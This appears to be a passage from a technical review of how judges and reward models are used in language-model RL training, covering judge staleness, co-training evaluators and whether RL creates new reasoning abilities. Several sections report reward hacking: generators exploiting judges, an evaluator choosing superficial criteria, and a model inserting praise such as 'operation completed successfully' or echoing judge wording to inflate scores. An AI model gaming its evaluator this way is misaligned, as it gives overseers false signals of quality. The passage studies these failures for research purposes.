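The argument about shared weights applies to language models too, but the size of the effect may differ. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using either the live model or a frozen copy of it as the judge. The judge described what was missing from each answer, and a second model scored the answer by comparing it with this description. The best and worst answers then became pairs for DPO.

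The training loss fell by 0.0059 with the frozen judge and by 0.0033 with the live one. Stranges and Yang expected a live judge to give less stable feedback, because its criticisms change whenever the generator does. The result supports that idea, but it doesn't show that the answers were better. A lower loss shows only that the generator fits the judge's preferences better, and it may do so by exploiting them.

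A frozen copy of the generator can work almost as well as a larger judge when the task supplies clear criteria. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, the score on HealthBench rose from 32.2 to 44.5. With judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters, it reached 43.7 to 45.9. On the other three test sets, the score with the frozen copy was also within two points of the score with the best judge.

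The rubrics contained outside knowledge, and the judge only had to decide whether an answer met them, so this doesn't mean that the model taught itself medicine. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a live judge, and another language model graded the final answers.

A frozen copy needs little extra memory if the KL penalty already requires one. Stranges and Yang used their reference model as the frozen judge. A frozen judge's verdicts can also be stored and reused, while a live judge's stored verdicts would soon be out of date. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a self-judging baseline in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B judges each distinct answer to a question once, and every attempt that gives that answer receives the same verdict.

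Each judge shapes the answers it grades, so comparing two finished runs doesn't show which judge was better on the same material. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, avoids this problem by replaying the judge's work. The researchers took the requests that GPT-5.4 had answered as judge at each step and sent them to the model in training, as it stood one step earlier. That model was good at only one of the judge's three jobs, but the replay measured agreement with GPT-5.4 rather than correctness, and it gave the model only one attempt, without written reasoning.

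### Why a frozen evaluator becomes stale

An evaluator's accuracy depends on the answers it grades. A reward model trained on clumsy answers may never have had to distinguish good answers from polished but false ones. As the generator improves or finds new ways to get high scores, more of its answers are unlike those the evaluator was trained on. The evaluator's scores then become less reliable even though its weights haven't changed, a problem researchers call staleness.

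Chen and Pan compared the frozen judge's ranking of new images with the outside scorers' rankings. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. The judge still ranked the original test images as well as before, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. A useful check needs both a fixed test set and new labels for the generator's latest outputs.

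They then tried refreshing the judge with its own labels. After every 2,000 training steps, the judge labelled some of the latest images, trained on those labels and was frozen again. Each refresh restored some agreement with the outside scorers, but the gain was temporary, and the highest correlation in each round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. This training can make the judge more familiar with the new images, but the labels repeat its mistakes about which images are good.

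### Refreshing with new outside labels

The usual remedy for staleness is to collect new comparisons of the generator's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, the generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a labeller chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then the generator. The generator had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labeller.

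After one round, the generator was severely over-optimised, and its gold score dropped below zero once its divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. When the researchers repeated the process and restarted the generator from the original model each time, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains became smaller after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

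Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because the reward model then had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. But training only on the latest 1,000 also beat the first round, so labels for recent answers help even when the number of labels stays the same.

Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining the comparisons they were trained on. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging their scores came close to the result from combining the comparisons.

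Restarting the generator each round also mattered. When the researchers continued from the previous round's generator, it could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then, its answers had lost much of their variety, so the new reward model had little to select from. A better evaluator may therefore not help a generator that has already collapsed. However, restarting discards the generator's earlier progress each round.

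The simulated labeller makes these results somewhat optimistic. It always applied the same preferences, whereas people disagree and sometimes make the same mistakes as the reward model. If people also like a false but convincing answer, asking them for more comparisons won't correct the reward.

### Replacing the judge

Developers can also refresh a judge by switching to a newer model, which is quick but can change what the score measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing the new judge on a fixed set of examples from the same kind of task before using its scores. If the new judge only gives higher marks to everything, developers can correct the scores. If it ranks the examples differently, they need to rescore the old answers. If it can no longer tell the examples apart, they shouldn't use it for that task.

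Even the correction is unnecessary with GRPO, because a constant added to every score cancels out. A change in the ranking would still affect training.

A new judge may also have the same weaknesses as the old one. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, Qwen3-4B also graded the answers from three of the runs, but its grades were not used in training. In two of those runs, the share of wrong answers that Qwen accepted rose from 34.5% to more than 61%. Switching to Qwen halfway through those two runs would have left much of the exploitation in place.

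### Training the evaluator and generator together

Some systems update the evaluator throughout training so that it keeps up with the generator. The two could then simply come to agree with each other, so these systems tie the reward to an anchor that the generator can't change, such as human labels, tests or an earlier evaluator.

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) alternated between updating a generator and updating a separate reward model. After each generator update, they trained the reward model to prefer the new generator's answers to the previous version's, which required no new human labels.

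This works only if the new answers are better. If the generator has learned to exploit the reward model, the method trains the reward model to prefer the exploit. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping pairs in which the previous reward model strongly preferred the older answer, mixing in preferences labelled by the original reward model, and starting each new reward model from the original one. They also stopped if the new generator won fewer than 60% of comparisons with the old one. However, all these checks depend on the original reward model or its successors, so they can miss an error that was there from the start.

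The length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. Another generator, Mistral-7B, reached a win rate of 46.8% with the updated reward model, up from 42.0% with the original. This suggests that the reward model had learned something useful beyond the first generator's habits. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. Shi and colleagues warn that over-optimisation could appear if the rounds continued without limit.

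SCORE, the system in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), uses the same weights for the generator and the evaluator. As generator, the model searches for documents and writes several research reports on a question. As evaluator, it chooses the grading criteria and scores the reports. Its reward for choosing criteria measures how closely the reports' conclusions agree.

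Agreement is a risky reward for the same reason as majority vote. When Zhu and colleagues froze the generator but kept training the evaluator, the evaluator learned to choose superficial criteria, which produced consistent reports with far fewer valid citations. Using ten reports per question instead of eight made the shared model collapse, perhaps because both roles then changed too quickly.

SCORE has three anchors. The evaluator can check claims against retrieved documents, a KL penalty limits how far the weights move, and GPT-5.2 controls which criteria the evaluator may choose. SCORE raised the overall score on a benchmark of research reports by 2.5 to 5.0 points, depending on the model and search system. Ordinary DPO came within about half a point of SCORE in three of the four comparisons, so the advantage of training both roles together was often small. GPT-5.2 also graded the final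 reports, so its grades may have favoured a system it had helped to guide.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also judges its own answers. For open-ended tasks, it compares them in pairs against rubrics. The developers first trained its judging on preference data, then kept updating it with results from tasks that programs can check. They hope the model will apply what it learns from checkable tasks to tasks without a clear right answer.

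DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier for mathematical proofs, where a correct final result is not enough. Human experts graded the first proofs, and the verifier learned to predict their grades and point out errors. A second evaluator checked whether those errors were real, so that the verifier couldn't get reward by inventing them. As the generator wrote harder proofs, the developers produced new labels without human graders by running the verifier many times on each proof, which involved much more checking than a single verdict.

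### What developers do now

Developers often combine several kinds of evaluator. DeepSeek-V4 combines programs with self-judging, which carries the risks of shared weights, but it also uses human annotations, so the standard for good judgment doesn't come from the model alone.

Alibaba's Qwen team uses a similar mixture in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. For some predictions, a program also checks whether a particular detail is right. The team combined the judge's scores and the program's results in a ratio of 9 to 1.

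The generator learned to exploit the judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or by repeating words from the judge's instructions. The developers responded by showing the judge only the predicted output, without the reasoning before it. They also had the judge require an exact match for details with only one correct value, so praise couldn't raise the score for those details. Part of the reward came from the program's checks, which praise couldn't affect.

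The team also tried two simpler rewards. In one, a judge decided whether the new prediction or the starting model's was closer to the real output, and the model learned slowly. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real computer, and the model barely improved. When a prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge could not reliably tell them apart, so its verdicts were mostly noise. An anchor is therefore useful only if it gives the evaluator a clear signal.

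### How many outside scores are needed?

Outside scores are expensive, but a system may not need one for every answer. Chen and Pan repaired their image generator by mixing internal and outside scores. For the first 250 steps, the judge shared the generator's weights, which let it follow the early changes. They then froze a copy of those weights to provide most of the rewards.

The live judge kept scoring the images, but only as a warning. When its scores moved unusually far from the frozen copy's, the outside scorers graded the three images in the group of 12 whose scores had risen most. This happened on about a quarter of the steps, so the outside scorers graded about one image in 16. Their grades replaced the internal reward for those images and helped to correct it for the others.

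On two benchmarks and with two generators, this method did better than having the outside scorers grade every image. Part of the advantage probably came from the internal judge, which also graded versions of each image with added noise and so gave more detailed feedback. Text has no direct equivalent of these noisy images, so a language model might need more outside scores. Requesting those scores where the evaluator seems to be changing could still work for text.

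The best choice depends on how long training will last and what outside information is available. A frozen evaluator with regular checks may be enough for a short run, but a long run needs new labels. Developers who share weights to save memory have to use some of the saved memory for anchors.

| Evaluator | Main cost | Likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen outside model | Running a second model | Exploitation and staleness | Stop when outside scores peak, vary the criteria |
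| Frozen copy of the generator | Little extra memory if a reference copy already exists | Exploitation of errors it shares with the generator | Add rubrics, documents or tests |
| Refreshed with its own labels | Extra training | Each refresh helps less | Use outside labels |
| Refreshed with new outside labels | Labelling in every round | Gains level off, labellers' own errors remain | Keep old labels, restart the generator |
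| Trained alongside the generator, with separate weights | Training two models | The evaluator learns to prefer exploits | Restart from the original evaluator, add new labels |
| Shares the generator's live weights | Least memory, but needs anchors | Exploitation and rewriting | Score with a frozen copy, or train the judging on outside labels |

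## Does an outside evaluator teach new abilities or strengthen old ones?

Training with an outside evaluator mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. It can also produce new methods, usually built from steps the model can already perform, but the clearest examples come from small, controlled tasks. Even an error-free evaluator can reward only the answers the model generates, so training depends on what the model is likely to sample.

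### Rare right answers seldom earn a reward

Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of producing the right answer to a problem. A group of 16 samples includes a right answer only 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁶). In the other groups, a perfect evaluator scores every answer zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most on the hardest problems, where the model most needs a new approach.

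A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any right answer, as would choosing tokens at random. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the starting model gets.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

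pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

They average this over all the problems in a test. In a made-up test with two problems, training could have this effect:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.997 | 0.61 |

The trained model does much better than the original when each gets one attempt. With 256 attempts each, the original model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model usually fails the second.

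### Evidence that training strengthens old abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after training with checked answers, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

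In one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, with eight samples per problem. The table shows results, in percent, on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Another version of this model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. A set of about 50 coding problems included one that only the trained model solved.

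AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could guess some correctly in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the original model had written at least one valid solution. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program rarely passes all its tests by accident.

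By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat the original however many attempts each was allowed. This would be expected if the solutions supplied methods that the original model lacked.

Later studies agree with these results, though some are weak tests. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, with 64 attempts at each problem. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original model also had 64 attempts per problem, and it solved all 29 school maths problems that training had apparently fixed. But 23.5% of its random samples on these problems were already correct, so the problems could hardly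 have shown a new ability.

### Why correct rewards can reduce variety

A model can become less likely to give a right answer even when the evaluator always rewards it. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If A and C are both right, the average reward is 0.7, so the three logits change by +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.675, 0.228 and 0.097. C becomes slightly less likely because A's logit rises much more.

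The total chance of a right answer still rises, from 0.70 to 0.77, so pass@k does not fall on this problem. The loss matters if another problem can be solved only by C's method, because the model uses the same weights for both problems. Ding cites an analysis of training with correct labels. In that analysis, small batches favoured the answers that happened to appear in them, and the resulting loss of variety spread between related problems.

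*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one sample in eight is right, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers to other problems less varied.

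In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems with at least seven of eight samples right grew from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1.

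Chen and colleagues also argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. On three benchmarks, the original model failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems, and the trained model solved 38 of them. However, the trained model failed 152 of the 711 problems that the original had solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem about once in 256 attempts can easily solve it zero times in one test and once in the next. Counting only problems with no successes in one test and at least five in the other reduces this noise. By that standard, the model gained 3 problems and lost 32. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so these figures are strong evidence that the model lost abilities but weak evidence that it gained new ones.

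A second experiment offers better support. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the original model's on both benchmarks they tested. GRPO would have provided no training signal on these problems, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, which leaves zero when all eight are equal. The experiment instead used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer without subtracting the average, which made those answers less likely and left more probability for others.

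This doesn't remove the sampling limit. For a single problem, the average push towards right answers is proportional to p/(1 − p), which is still tiny when p is 0.001. The model could also already solve many of the problems occasionally, since a problem it solves 5% of the time produces eight failures in a row 66% of the time. The gain may therefore come mostly from these problems and from no longer training on easy ones.

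A more refined version, which gives hard problems the most weight, kept pass@256 at or slightly above the original level on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems solved in a single run. The tradeoff was a lower pass@1 than GRPO's on all four benchmarks.

### Longer training

Researchers at Nvidia proposed in 2025 that standard training runs are too short to produce new abilities. Their method, ProRL, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and other tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the Nvidia researchers argued that the trained model could solve some problems that the original model could not, even with extensive sampling.

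ProRL periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a newer version of the generator. This lets gains build up over rounds, as in the majority-vote example. If β is 0.5 and right answers earn a reward of 1, a right answer's probability would rise from 0.001 to only 0.007 with a fixed reference. With a new reference each round, it would reach 0.05 in the second round, 0.29 in the third and 0.75 in the fourth. Training can therefore gradually make a rare answer common, if the model samples it often enough at the start to earn any reward.

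*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps with 16 samples per prompt, and that mathematics scores later fell. Scores rose again when training continued from the same model with 512 samples per prompt. If the model has a 0.001 probability of producing an answer in one sample, a group of 512 has a 40% chance of including it. Thirty-two groups of 16 would have the same chance if the model stayed fixed, but the updates between groups could make the answer rarer before it appeared.

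Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to large groups missing fewer right answers. Probabilities must sum to one, so rewarding the sampled answers can lower the probability of right answers that weren't sampled. In a simulation with 10,000 right tokens among 128,000, no right token lost probability when the groups were large enough. But nearly all the right tokens started out equally likely. When one right answer starts out much more likely than another, as A did above, the rarer one can lose probability even with unlimited samples. The higher scores also don't show that the model solved problems it could never solve before.

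### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, including a later version of ProRL. All the starting models could already reason at length, unlike most of those in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. Each model wrote eight answers per problem in physics and mathematics, under a limit on length. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

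- **Finishing:** the model completes its answer within the limit more often.
- **Reliability:** its completed answers are right more often.
- **Reach:** it solves problems on which the starting model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the reverse.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. With longer limits, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four test sets, and longer training was not associated with higher reach.

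Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. The largest group contained 121 problems, and the starting models solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Some of the other differences disappeared when the models wrote new answers, and some were only in how the answer was written. Only 5 of the 144 problems showed a real difference in physics, and two of these came from ProRL.

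But the result for ProRL depends on which problems count as unsolved by the starting model. At ProRL's training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain in physics came from finishing answers. ProRL's reach would be 6.7 points if problems that the starting model never got right counted as unsolved even when some of its answers were cut off. Across the models Yang retested, the starting models solved fewer than half of such problems even with 64,000 tokens, so some of what Yang classes as finishing may be new ability.

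AI models have proved theorems that were new to mathematics, but such a proof doesn't show which stage of training supplied the ability. The model also learned from pretraining and fine-tuning, and a proof checker may have selected a working proof from thousands of attempts. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model saved just before that stage, with the same tools, length limit and number of attempts.

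### Combining known steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task in which they could check every step and knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. The model reduces a string of letters to a single target letter by replacing groups of letters. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They taught a small Transformer to apply one rule at a time, then trained it with a reward for reaching the target letter. Many problems needed more steps than fit within the 256-token limit.

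After about 5,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model increasingly used valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. By round 12,500, shortcuts were more common than single-rule steps. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers improved it faster than GRPO at first, but progress then stalled. Fine-tuning reinforced every step in a successful answer, including invalid steps that hadn't made the answer fail. GRPO also used failed answers, so steps that were more common in failures became less likely. The evaluator didn't check individual steps in either method.

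The new shortcuts also depended on the model having seen unbroken chains of reductions in pretraining. When it had seen as many reductions but in shorter chains, it did not reliably develop shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which they first taught to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. It solved 39 of 40 circuits when the solution fit within the limit, but few that needed longer solutions, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that was absent from its demonstrations and never required in training.

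Yang would probably class most of these gains as finishing, because the starting model knew the steps but could not fit them within the limit. With a longer limit, it might solve the same circuits one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a new method without greatly changing which problems a model could solve with unlimited time.

### Making rare solutions easier to find

Training on easier problems can make a hard solution more likely by rewarding the steps it requires. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each with an independent probability of 0.03. Only 1.4% of groups of 16 samples would include an answer with both steps. If training on easier problems raises each step's probability to 0.3, 78% of groups would include one. In the letter task, 60% of the training problems had solutions that fit within the limit, so the model could earn rewards while it was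 still learning shortcuts.

Exploration bonuses are another option. Unlike a majority vote, a correct evaluator can reward a rare right answer once the bonus brings it into the samples. But the bonus has to encourage different solutions, not just different wording. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less certain about individual tokens while their final answers became less varied. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling as random as the original model's, its pass@k improved only slightly and remained lower than the original's.

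In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed, up to 256. They chose 20 that were very hard or just beyond what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions contained information that the evaluator's verdicts did not, so the gain can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

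Helping a model with some problems doesn't always improve its performance on others. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and supplied the correct physical set-up in five ways, including hints and a teacher's full solutions. None of the four versions Yang could evaluate clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. In the ordinary run, repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not help with other hard problems. These runs lasted at most 60 updates, far fewer than ProRL's, so they don't rule out a benefit from longer training.
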